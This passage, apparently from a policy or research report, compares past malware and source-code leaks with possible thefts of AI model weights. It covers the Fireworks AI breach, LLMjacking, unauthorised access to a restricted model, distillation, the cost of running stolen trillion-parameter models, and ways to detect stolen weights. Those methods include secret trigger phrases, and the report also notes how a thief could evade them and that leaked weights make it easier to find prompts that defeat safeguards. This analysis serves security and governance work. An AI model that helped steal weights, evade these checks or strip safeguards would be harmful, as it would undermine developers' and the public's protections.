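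The first known reuse was reported in August, about three and a half months after the public leak. eWEEK's *Malware With Zeus Bank Fraud Features Discovered in the Wild* reported that someone had added parts of Zeus to an existing worm called Ramnit, and that a new kit called Ice IX was on sale for $1,800. But Securelist's *Ice IX, the first crimeware based on the leaked ZeuS sources* dates Ice IX to the beginning of 2011. If that is right, its maker must have obtained the code privately before the public leak.

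ThreatDown's *The life and death of the ZeuS Trojan* names six more variants. The most damaging was GameOver, which caused losses of about $100 million. The group behind it also used it for espionage, according to Peterson's *GameOver Zeus* (2015). The losses from GameOver are poor evidence of what the leak did, because its operator was believed to be the original author of Zeus, who would not have needed the leak. *Configuring Zeus* (Hutchings and Clayton, 2017) reports this belief, and Peterson traces the group to an earlier private version of Zeus. GameOver is still often counted as a product of the leak, including in *Configuring Zeus*, partly because researchers first identified it in October 2011, five months after the leak.

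Security firms expected the Zeus leak to cause a wave of bank fraud. Rashid (2011), in *Zeus Source Code Leak Means Even More Banking Malware*, warned that almost anyone could now build an attack. Researchers at Delft University of Technology later checked this using about 11,000 of the files that list which websites infected computers should target. In *Why Them?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, 2014), they report that the number of new botnets, which are groups of infected machines controlled by one operator, fell from about 48 a month before the leak to 33 a month after it. The number of websites under attack averaged about 600 a month over the whole period, and the leak did not increase it.

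The researchers suggest that the criminals were short of something other than software. To get money out of a victim's account, they needed money mules, people who receive stolen funds and pass them on. If criminals have enough software for *T* thefts a month and enough mules for *M*, the number of thefts is

min(*T*, *M*).

If criminals have enough software for 5,000 thefts but only enough mules, the people who move the stolen money, for 600, they can complete only 600 thefts. A leak that doubles the supply of software doesn't increase that number. One bank told the researchers that it let some fraudulent transfers continue until they exposed the mule, because mules were harder for the criminals to replace.

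The Delft figures contradict the prediction that free code would mean more Zeus attacks. They don't show that bank fraud as a whole stayed flat, because they may leave out some criminals who switched from Zeus to a descendant such as Citadel. Zeus also remained difficult to use. Hutchings and Clayton found people on criminal forums asking for, trading and stealing the files needed to set it up. After the leak, some sellers offered Zeus as a subscription and handled the technical work for their customers.

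### Mirai

The Mirai malware took over cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords. Its operators used these devices to flood websites with traffic until real visitors couldn't get through. On 30 September 2016, one of its authors published the source code on a hacking forum. The release was deliberate, so it wasn't strictly a leak, but the code spread as leaked code does. The authors hoped to hide among the new users as the police closed in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, but the FBI identified them.

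Other people were running large Mirai botnets within about two weeks of the code's release. On 21 October, one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and many others. Antonakakis and colleagues found that this botnet used different servers from the original one and that its malware samples showed no sign of further development. Its operator therefore seems to have carried out the best-known Mirai attack with little or no improvement to the released code. The researchers think the attack was probably aimed at online gaming and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident.

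Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the number of infected devices from the traffic:

| Date | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| First 20 hours, August 2016 | About 65,000 |
| September 2016 | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| Late November 2016 | 600,000 (brief peak) |
| Late February 2017 | About 100,000 |

The release came between the second and third rows, but it doesn't fully explain the rise. The November peak followed a new variant that infected home routers through a software flaw, and the number fell after Deutsche Telekom fixed its customers' routers. An outsider probably added that feature, so the release contributed to the peak. But the operators were competing for one pool of badly protected devices, and each copy of Mirai tried to remove its rivals, so the number of botnets could grow much faster than the number of infected devices.

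The researchers collected 1,028 samples and found 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, though they could not prove that each set had a different operator. Over five months they recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, including a Liberian phone company, Minecraft servers and a Russian cooking blog. Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control-server addresses the researchers watched.

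Mirai is also the best recent evidence of how long leaked malware stays in use. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* (2026) describes two related botnets, Aisuru and Kimwolf, that descend from it. They produced an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the September 2016 attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website. Their operators sold access to other criminals through Discord and Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted these and two other botnets in March 2026, and that the four had together taken over more than three million devices.

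Another botnet found in 2026, Evooo1Bot, still uses Mirai's attack component, but its developers have greatly extended the rest. Ten years after Mirai's code was released, much of the damage from such botnets probably comes from newer work and the larger number of devices online, so the 2016 release isn't responsible for all of it.

### The NSA's tools

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing exploits apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, let an attacker run programs on other people's Windows computers over a network.

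The NSA had kept the flaw secret so that it could exploit it. When the agency realised that the Shadow Brokers had EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April.

On 12 May, four weeks later, ransomware called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to SC Magazine's *The top cybersecurity threats for 2017*. CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, lists Britain's National Health Service, Renault, FedEx and the Russian interior ministry among the victims. On 27 June NotPetya, malware disguised as ransomware, used the same exploit and destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

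WannaCry allows an unusually direct comparison of an attack before and after a leak. emptywheel's *Minority Report* (2017) notes that the security company Avast had seen a first version in February, before the EternalBlue exploit was public. That version attracted little attention, but the later one, which used the leaked exploit, became a global emergency. The exploit probably accounts for most of the difference. Its effect on NotPetya is less clear, because NotPetya had other ways to spread and would have done some of its damage without EternalBlue.

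Like revoking a leaked key, the patch made the exploit useless on every computer that installed it. Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* (2017) argues that this early warning prevented a much worse disaster. But WannaCry struck 59 days after the patch came out, and many organisations still hadn't installed it. Some were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer normally supported.

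### Babuk and LockBit

Gang members were behind both of these ransomware leaks. In September 2021 a Babuk developer leaked the source code of the gang's tools, including one for attacking ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one machine. An attacker who locks an ESXi machine can shut down dozens of a company's systems at once.

Through early 2022, SentinelLABS found few signs that criminals were reusing Babuk's leaked code, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and occasional Windows ransomware. Around May 2022, eight months after the leak, Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targets EXSi Devices* described Cheerscrypt, which was based on Babuk and which criminals had used in several attacks. By mid-2023, SentinelLABS had counted ten ransomware families with ESXi tools based on Babuk.

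The gangs that used the Babuk code differed widely in skill. Conti was large and well organised, with middle managers and a personnel department, but its leaked chats from around early 2021 show that it had trouble getting an ESXi tool to work. It had a working one by April 2022, and similarities in the code suggest that the Babuk code helped. Smaller groups tended to change the code less. One of them, Ransom House, had previously claimed that it stole data without locking files.

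LockBit's leak took even less work to use. On 21 September 2022, a developer working for the gang leaked its builder, a program that produces ready-to-use ransomware from a list of settings (RH-ISAC's *LockBit 3.0 Builder Code Leak Technical Analysis*). The security company Kaspersky investigated an attack that used the builder "immediately" after the leak, according to Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* (2023). The attackers called themselves the National Hazard Agency, a previously unknown name. SC Media reports that they demanded a $3 million ransom.

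Kaspersky examined 396 samples of this version of LockBit. According to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*, 312 of them came from the leaked builders. Many samples used the default settings, which Kaspersky attributed to haste or laziness. In 77 samples the ransom note didn't mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made them. Outsiders probably made more than 77, since some may have kept the LockBit name to frighten victims. The count also doesn't show how many groups were involved, because one group can produce many files.

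LockBit already let other criminals use its ransomware and paid them up to 80% of each ransom. With the leaked builder, criminals LockBit would have accepted could keep the whole ransom, about 25% more, and work independently of the gang. The leak made a bigger difference to people LockBit would have turned away.

### How quickly criminals reused the tools

| Tool | Became public | First well-documented reuse | Interval | Later count |
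|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | May 2011 | Ramnit and Ice IX | 3.5 months | 8 named descendants, one doubtful |
| Mirai | 30 September 2016 | Attack on Dyn | 3 weeks | 116 branches by 2018 |
| EternalBlue | 14 April 2017 | WannaCry | 4 weeks | 2 global outbreaks in 11 weeks |
| Babuk | September 2021 | Cheerscrypt | 8 months | 10 families by 2023 |
| LockBit builder | 21 September 2022 | National Hazard Agency | Very short | 77 samples without LockBit's name |

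The intervals are upper limits, because criminals may have used the code before anyone noticed an attack and recognised the code in it. If investigators recognise one attack in 20, the first one they report will on average be the twentieth. SentinelLABS points out that researchers mostly watch Windows, so they may have overlooked early uses of Babuk's ESXi code.

Still, the differences in timing make sense. The LockBit builder was finished software with a settings file, and criminals used it almost at once. Babuk's code needed compiling and adapting to a kind of system that few ransomware programmers knew well. The Zeus code also worked immediately, but the first known recipients built it into their own products, which takes longer than using it as is.

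The most harmful reuse came from people who already had skills and resources. The US and British governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military. North Korea and Russia could have developed or bought other exploits, but the leak gave them a very good one for free. Many more less skilled criminals gained tools they could not have written, but each did far less damage.

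### How far the comparison with model weights holds

All five tools were made to break into, disrupt or steal from other people's computers. A general language model has many harmless uses, and a criminal has to work out how to apply it, remove any safeguards and find whatever else the crime requires. The Zeus leak suggests that a leaked model would help criminals most where it supplied something they lacked, such as the skill to adapt Babuk's code, and least where they were short of something it couldn't supply, such as money mules.

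The malware also ran on almost any device, including cameras, whereas the 405-billion-parameter Llama model needs at least eleven 80-gigabyte chips to run at full precision. At the $1.50 per chip per hour that one early LLaMA user paid, renting them would cost about $400 a day. That would deter a curious teenager, but not a gang that demands $3 million from a single victim.

Patches would also offer less protection against a stolen model than they did against EternalBlue. Software companies can fix the flaws the model finds, but a sufficiently capable one could then be used to look for others.

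Even if only a few groups could afford the hardware to run a leaked model, other people might still be able to use it. Criminals turned both Zeus and Mirai into services for customers who lacked the skill to operate the malware themselves. A group with enough chips could do the same with a leaked model, and its customers would need only an internet connection.

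## Thefts in which the thief kept the files private

The Shadow Brokers seem to have held EternalBlue for months before publishing it, and cheat makers traded the code of Grand Theft Auto V for more than a year before the public could download it. Other thieves never publish the files. Their victims have no public copies to take down and may not know about the theft, so much less is known about these cases than about public leaks.

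### Why a thief might not publish

A stolen file is often worth more to the thief if few other people have it. A company with a rival's model can offer a similar service without paying for the training, but it loses that advantage if everyone can download the weights. A government that steals an adversary's model and publishes it also gives it to every other government. Publishing also reveals the theft to the owner, and a spy usually wants to steal the next version too.

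People who sell stolen files need them to stay scarce. The sellers of CD Projekt's source code said they had promised the buyer not to distribute it again, perhaps because the buyer wanted to be the only one with it. Brokers also trade in stolen hacking tools. In February 2026 the United States sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian exploit broker, for the theft and resale of American cyber tools, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. An exploit loses value after publication partly because the software's maker can fix the flaw. Model weights keep working after publication, but people who want them no longer have to pay the thief.

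An extortionist is selling silence. Suppose publication would cost the owner *L*, and the thief would publish with probability *q*₀ if the owner refuses to pay and *q*₁ if the owner pays. Leaving aside the law and the risk of encouraging more thefts, the most the owner should pay is

(*q*₀ − *q*₁)*L*.

If *L* is $10 million and paying cuts the chance of publication from 90% to 30%, paying is worth up to $6 million to the victim. Once the file is public, the victim gains nothing by paying. But a gang also needs future victims to believe its threats, so it has a reason to publish when a victim refuses, as the thieves did with the files of EA and MSI. If the victim pays, the file may stay private and outsiders may never hear about the theft, so the known extortion cases are mostly those in which the victim refused to pay.

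Most hobbyists, by contrast, can't sell a leaked file or build a company on it, but publishing it earns them thanks and attention, even if only under a username. Someone who mainly wants to hurt the owner may also publish. The NSA lost a working exploit when the Shadow Brokers published it, whatever the group's motive.

A private theft can also become public against the thief's wishes. Suppose *n* people hold a file and each has a probability *r* of passing it on in a given year. The chance that it stays among them for *t* years is

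(1 − *r*)^(*nt*).

If six holders each have a 10% chance of leaking the files in a given year, the chance that the files stay private is 53% after one year and 28% after two. Six people, an Apple employee and five friends, first had Apple's iBoot code, and it got out after about a year. A disciplined intelligence agency should do better, though the NSA also lost control of its tools.

### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

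The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's 2024 count of one, or arguably two, leading models that had leaked irreversibly, because RAND included leaks that weren't thefts. Its examples were LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu, and neither seems to have involved a break-in.

The NovelAI theft is harder to reconcile with the safety report. The company acknowledged the break-in and later sent takedown notices about people distributing the leaked model, so this was a confirmed and public theft of weights in the ordinary sense of the words.

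The safety report may have excluded the NovelAI case because it counted only leading general-purpose models, and NovelAI's model drew anime pictures. Or it may have required stronger confirmation, since NovelAI's announcement mentioned proprietary software and source code rather than weights. The narrower scope seems more likely, because people who worry about stolen weights mostly worry about the most capable models. It is also possible that the contributors didn't have NovelAI in mind.

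| Weights | Taken by an intruder | Complete model | Leading general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Miqu, 2024 | No | Yes, quantised | Arguably |
| Fireworks' customers, 2026 | Yes | No | Unknown |

Although it is false that nobody has ever stolen a model's weights, the narrow version of the claim still holds as of December 2026, because no publicly known case meets all three conditions.

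### The Fireworks AI breaches

The facts of the Fireworks case took more than a month to emerge. On 6 October 2026, the company noticed that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first notice, it said the intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs, including access keys that customers had stored there. The security engineer Marc David reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) that Fireworks at that point had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models or datasets.

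Its 9 November update was worse because it added the datasets and "incomplete models", as quoted by Claims Journal. David and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describe these as incomplete model weights. 杨's Chinese summary uses a word that means unfinished, which suggests the models were still in training. The distinction matters to a thief because a copy saved halfway through training will usually run, though less well, while a set of weights with missing files may not run at all.

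The other intrusion began on 23 October, at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day the intruders used their access to the cloud company to reach those machines and run their own program. According to 杨, Fireworks detected this the same day. The breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Claims Journal.

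Even when a company detects an intrusion at once, it can take weeks to work out what the intruders copied. Notion, which makes workplace software and was a Fireworks customer, published a timeline in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks and deleted everything it had stored there, though this could not affect any copies the intruders had made. On 6 November, Fireworks said customer data might be involved, and two days later it confirmed that an affected dataset included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI.

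Fireworks linked the activity to a criminal group that was after money. The group apparently practised LLMjacking, which means stealing access to AI models and reselling it while the victim pays the bills. Greig reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations.

Stolen access suits such a group better than stolen weights would. The group needs no chips of its own, and it can resell models whose weights have never left their developers. But the victim can cancel the access, as Microsoft did with its stolen login key. The group may have come across the unfinished weights while looking for keys. Those weights may not have been worth much, because Fireworks mainly runs open-weight models, and its customers' models were probably fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download.

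By early December, there was still no known public report of anyone offering the weights for sale or download. This is weak evidence that the thief didn't pass them on, because the update was less than four weeks old, a sale to a single buyer would leave no public trace, and outsiders who don't know which models were involved would struggle to recognise them.

The stolen keys and credentials were much more visible. Uber says an intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. The coding company Cursor says a key it had given Fireworks opened a store of records from its programming agents, and that passwords in those records led to a tampered version of a Claude Code extension. Cursor's systems served it to users for about 11 hours on 29 October. Both companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, though David notes nobody has confirmed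 that one intrusion caused all the incidents. People who used the stolen keys had to connect to somebody else's computers, where they could leave traces, whereas stolen weights can be run without such contact.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The best-documented theft of this kind from an AI company involved files about the computers that train models. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account, and he continued for almost a year. According to the indictment, he uploaded more than 500 files.

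Google had software meant to catch this kind of theft. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, Ding allegedly copied text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google also logged employees' file transfers and restricted access to the material, but Ding was allowed to see it.

Meanwhile, he was preparing to compete with Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then started a company of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Publishing the files would have given others the same opportunity.

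Google became suspicious on 2 December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to another personal account. That was about 18 months after the first upload and seven months after the main series ended. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. He resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which would be after he signed the statement.

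Google realised how serious the matter was only when it discovered that Ding had presented at a Chinese start-up programme. It then checked its security footage and found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he meant or knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and prosecutors pointed to his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found no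 indication that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the government (ruling quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) puts it at $2,500. Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

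Google may have lost only the secrecy of its files. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The files described chips, networking equipment and the software that coordinates them. A competitor would have needed engineers, factories and years of work to build anything from them, whereas it could have used model weights almost immediately.

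More worryingly, Google took 18 months to notice the theft, and by then Ding had uploaded more files and advertised his plans to investors. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A careful thief who stopped in May 2023 and never started a company might have escaped notice.

The 18-month delay comes from a single case and should not be treated as typical. The State Department noticed Storm-0558 in its email about a month after the first known access, but only because its analysts had written their own alert. The average known delay is also shorter than the true average, because it leaves out thefts that nobody has discovered yet. If owners discovered thefts at a steady rate, after 18 months on average, about half of the thefts committed a year ago would still be undiscovered.

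A theft of weights should be easier to notice than a theft of documents, because the files are larger. To take the 810 gigabytes of the 405-billion-parameter Llama over the same 346 days, Ding would have had to upload about 2.3 gigabytes a day. But someone whose job involves moving model files could more easily explain that traffic.

### Gaining from a model without its weights

A thief who wants a model's abilities may not need the file. Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos Preview model only to security researchers and approved organisations, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Techzine's *As Mythos fixes Mozilla flaws, unauthorized access spells disaster* describes a report from April 2026 that an unauthorised group had got access anyway. It also mentions that the model had helped fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Someone with the same access could look for flaws to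 exploit. The report was about access to the model, not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could in principle see the group's requests and shut the group out.

In distillation, outsiders send a model a large number of requests and train their own model on the answers. Stanford's Alpaca, a small example, was trained on an OpenAI model's answers. The developer can close the account afterwards, but it can't take back the answers or the new model. US agencies issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026.

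A distilled model is usually an imperfect copy because it learns what the requests covered, whereas stolen weights contain the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about. But distillation is cheaper and less risky than breaking into a data centre, and resold access would suit it because the requests come from a real customer's account. A competitor that can get most of what it wants through distillation has less reason to steal weights, which may partly explain why so few weight thefts are known.

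### What would reveal a private theft of weights

The owner has the best chance of noticing the theft while the thief is copying the file. Logs might show an account reading all of a model's weights for no obvious reason, or an unusually large transfer to an outside address, but somebody has to keep the logs and look at them.

After that, the owner has to wait for the thief to do something visible. An extortionist will get in touch and usually send a sample to prove possession. A reseller has to tell potential buyers what is for sale. Investigators learned of Ding's ambitions from a pitch to investors. An arrest or a talkative accomplice could expose another thief.

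The answers a company sells might reveal that its model is stolen. Many models make characteristic mistakes or call themselves by the wrong name, but these habits are weak evidence of theft because a distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, can pick them up too. The probabilities a model assigns to every possible next token are better evidence, because two copies of the same weights give almost exactly the same probabilities for any text, while a distilled model gives different ones. The developer could also train its model to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, then try that phrase on suspicious services. A careful thief can make both tests less reliable by hiding the probabilities and fine-tuning the model.

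Another possible sign of theft is the sudden appearance of many prompts that reliably defeat the official model's safeguards, because such prompts are much easier to find with access to the weights. People also find them by trial and error, so this would justify an investigation but not an accusation.

A government that runs a stolen model in its own data centre, for its own analysts, may produce none of these signs after it finishes copying the model. Outsiders might learn of the theft only if a defector reveals it, another country's spies discover it, or someone steals the file from the thief.

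The lack of reports therefore says little about thefts of this kind. Let *P* be the probability someone assigned to a theft before looking for reports, and *d* the chance that a theft would have become public by now. If there are no reports, the probability should fall to

*P*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *Pd*).

This example uses a starting probability of 30%, chosen only for illustration. A torrent of a famous model would be almost impossible to miss, so *d*, the chance that the public would find out, might be 95%. If there were no reports of a public leak, its probability would fall to about 2%. For a quiet theft by a spy agency, *d* might be 10%, and a lack of reports would lower the probability only to 28%. Nobody knows the right value of *d*, but any defensible estimate for a capable government must be far below the one for a torrent.

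## Which findings carry over to today's largest models

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters. Mistral Large 4, whose weights were published in October 2026, has a trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, has 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's official description, *Kimi K3*.

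Companies that keep their weights private rarely reveal how large their models are. The calculations below therefore use a hypothetical leaked model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each, which takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes).

### Copying a terabyte

The table shows how long larger models would take to download at the speeds Shawn Presser recorded for LLaMA, and the fewest chips that can hold each model's weights. Kimi K3's file size comes from Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026).

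| Model | Size | Time at 11 MB/s | Time at 40 MB/s | 80 GB chips | 141 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 131 GB | 3.3 hours | 55 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 810 GB | 20 hours | 5.6 hours | 11 | 6 |
| Assumed model, 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | 25 hours | 7 hours | 13 | 8 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | 39 hours | 11 hours | 20 | 12 |

The larger file would spread much more slowly by torrent at first. The doubling model gave 4,096 copies of LLaMA after three days. With a 25-hour download, it gives 4 copies after three days, 64 after a week and 8,192 after two weeks. The owner would therefore have a few days, rather than a few hours, when there might be few enough copies to track down.

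A single fast mirror would use up most of that time. Presser got 200 megabytes per second from Meta's own link, and at that speed a terabyte takes 83 minutes. Connections that fast are common in data centres, and anyone able to run the model at a useful speed probably has a machine in one. File size therefore mostly holds back people who couldn't have used the model anyway.

Fewer people would also keep a copy out of curiosity, since a terabyte would fill the whole drive on many laptops. The torrent would then be more likely to stall, but a few determined holders can still keep the file available.

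### The hardware to run it

Running the model is a bigger obstacle than copying it. Holding the weights alone takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100, or eight with 141 gigabytes, such as the H200. The chips also need working memory for the text the model is processing. For Kimi K3, Yotta Labs says this can reach hundreds of gigabytes when many people send long requests.

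Cloud companies usually rent out these chips in servers of eight, so someone using H100s would probably need sixteen. In October 2026 IntuitionLabs found that two of the cheaper providers, Runpod and Lambda, charged $3.99 per H100 per hour, while Amazon charged $6.88 without a commitment. At those prices, sixteen H100s cost $64 to $110 an hour, or about $1,500 to $2,600 a day. By comparison, one user was running the largest LLaMA for $1.50 an hour in March 2023.

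Newer chips have more memory, so a model needs fewer of them. The Kimi K3 setup guide for vLLM, a free program for running language models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300s or eight of AMD's equivalent, each with 288 gigabytes. Yotta Labs says one eight-chip server isn't enough, but it considered only chips with 192 gigabytes or less. Four of the 288-gigabyte chips could hold the assumed one-trillion-parameter model.

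The cost per token can be very low if many people share the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* reports measured costs for a programming workload ranging from 8 cents per million tokens on Nvidia's GB300 to 26 cents on AMD's MI355X. On the older H200 the cost was $4.85, about 60 times the cost on the GB300 at a similar speed. The H200s were so much more expensive because they could serve only about one user at a time, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar*.

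These figures assume that the chips are always busy and cost what the largest cloud companies spend to own and operate them, which SemiAnalysis puts at $1.22 an hour for an H200. Someone who rents would pay several times more.

### Who could still use it

Companies, governments and well-funded criminals could afford to run the full model at these prices, but most of the people who experimented with LLaMA at home in March 2023 couldn't. Someone who needed the model for a single job could rent sixteen H100s for a weekend for about $3,100.

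Anyone with money and modest technical skill can rent the chips needed to run a very large model. In *Kimi K3*, the rental company Vast.ai advertises ready-to-run templates for that model on rented chips. A respectable company probably wouldn't offer a template for a stolen model, but a customer can rent an empty server and upload any weights, and the provider may not know what is running.

The measured costs also favour criminal services that sell access to the model, because serving many customers on the newest chips costs far less per token than serving one on an old server. Police would have a better chance against a few such services than against thousands of private copies, since a service has to attract customers and take payments.

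Quantisation would help if the leaked weights were at 8 bits or more. At 4 bits, the assumed model would be 500 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. But the leaked weights may already be at about 4 bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to work at about 4 bits and published it that way, and Yotta Labs warns that compressing it further usually makes the answers noticeably worse.

The design of recent models offers another way to run them cheaply. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 have many parts but use only a few of them for each token. Mistral's model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The computer still has to store all of the parts, because any of them could be used for the next token. But it reads far less for each token, so slower and cheaper memory becomes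 practical.

Suppose a server without graphics chips has 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory and can read 400 gigabytes per second from it. At 8 bits per parameter, it has to read 49 gigabytes per token, which limits it to about 8 tokens per second. A 300-word answer would take about 50 seconds, compared with about 17 minutes for a model that used all of its trillion parameters for every token. So a patient person with one large server could ask a model like this questions. A long programming or hacking task would be much less practical, because writing a million tokens at that speed takes 35 hours.

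People who can't run the leaked model could still benefit if someone trained a smaller one on its answers. Stanford did this with answers from an OpenAI model. They also have less reason to want the leaked model, because smaller open-weight models have improved so much. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score on a general index of ability, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

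Cost already limits the use of models that anyone may download. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge, more than named any other. A leaked model would attract fewer hobbyists than LLaMA did, so people would probably derive fewer models from it.

### Ord's argument that stolen weights are losing value

A thief who takes a model's weights avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it. In 2025 many AI developers were improving their models' answers by having them reason for longer, which uses more computing power for every question. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that securing weights would matter less if most progress came from using more computing power in this way.

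Ord describes a model that needs about as much computing power as GPT-4 to train, but 100 times as much to run. Stealing it would save a thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord says that cost falls about fourfold each year as chips and methods improve, so the reported $78 million for training GPT-4 would fall to about $5 million after two years. A thief who wanted to serve about as many customers as a leading AI company would spend much more than that on inference.

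A rough formula in Ord's appendix makes it possible to check when this holds. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the training data, *d* the number of questions that users ask and *I* the number of tokens in each answer. Leaving out constants and later stages of training, the total computing power is approximately

*ND* + *dNI*.

The first term is training, which the thief avoids, and the second is inference. The share of the total that the theft saves is therefore

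*D* / (*D* + *dI*).

Ord gives 10 trillion as a typical value of *D* for a GPT-4-level model. If the thief asks a billion questions and each answer has 1,000 tokens, the theft saves 91% of the total. If each answer takes 100,000 tokens, it saves only 9%. But a thief who asks a million questions at 100,000 tokens each still saves 99%.

The argument is therefore strongest for a company that wants to compete with the model's owner, and much weaker for a spy agency or criminal gang with a limited number of valuable tasks. Ord points out that someone with a single question could spend an enormous amount on the answer before it added noticeably to the total. Many of these thieves also couldn't have trained a leading model at any price, so the training cost they avoid is a poor measure of what the weights are worth to them.

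Long tasks also appear affordable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an attempt costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $46 with GLM-5.2, both open-weight models, at the developers' advertised prices. If those costs were a hundred times higher, an attempt would cost $119 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $4,600 with GLM-5.2.

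The cost of running a model has also been falling. Mozilla found that the lowest price for GPT-4-level answers fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Someone who can't afford to run a stolen model today may be able to later, though the model will be less remarkable by then.

Ord's scenario also assumed that the computing power used in training would stop growing, or nearly so. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-4. It calls the Grok 4 figure speculative, but even a much smaller increase would make the weights more expensive to reproduce.

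Developers can also use extra inference during training, as Ord discusses. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chose moves by searching through thousands of continuations. Its developers repeatedly trained the underlying network to predict the results of that search. The finished program was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, and even the lower rating is about the level of a human professional. Much of what the program had learned from searching was therefore in its weights, where a thief could copy it.

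If AI companies do the same with language models, heavy spending on inference makes the weights more valuable. Since companies can spend on both training and deployment, Ord's argument is a good reason to expect fewer commercial imitators after a leak, but little reason to stop protecting the weights.

### How long a leaked model stays ahead

A leaked model adds the most danger while nobody can legally download an equally capable one. The best estimate of how long that lasts is the lag between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability.

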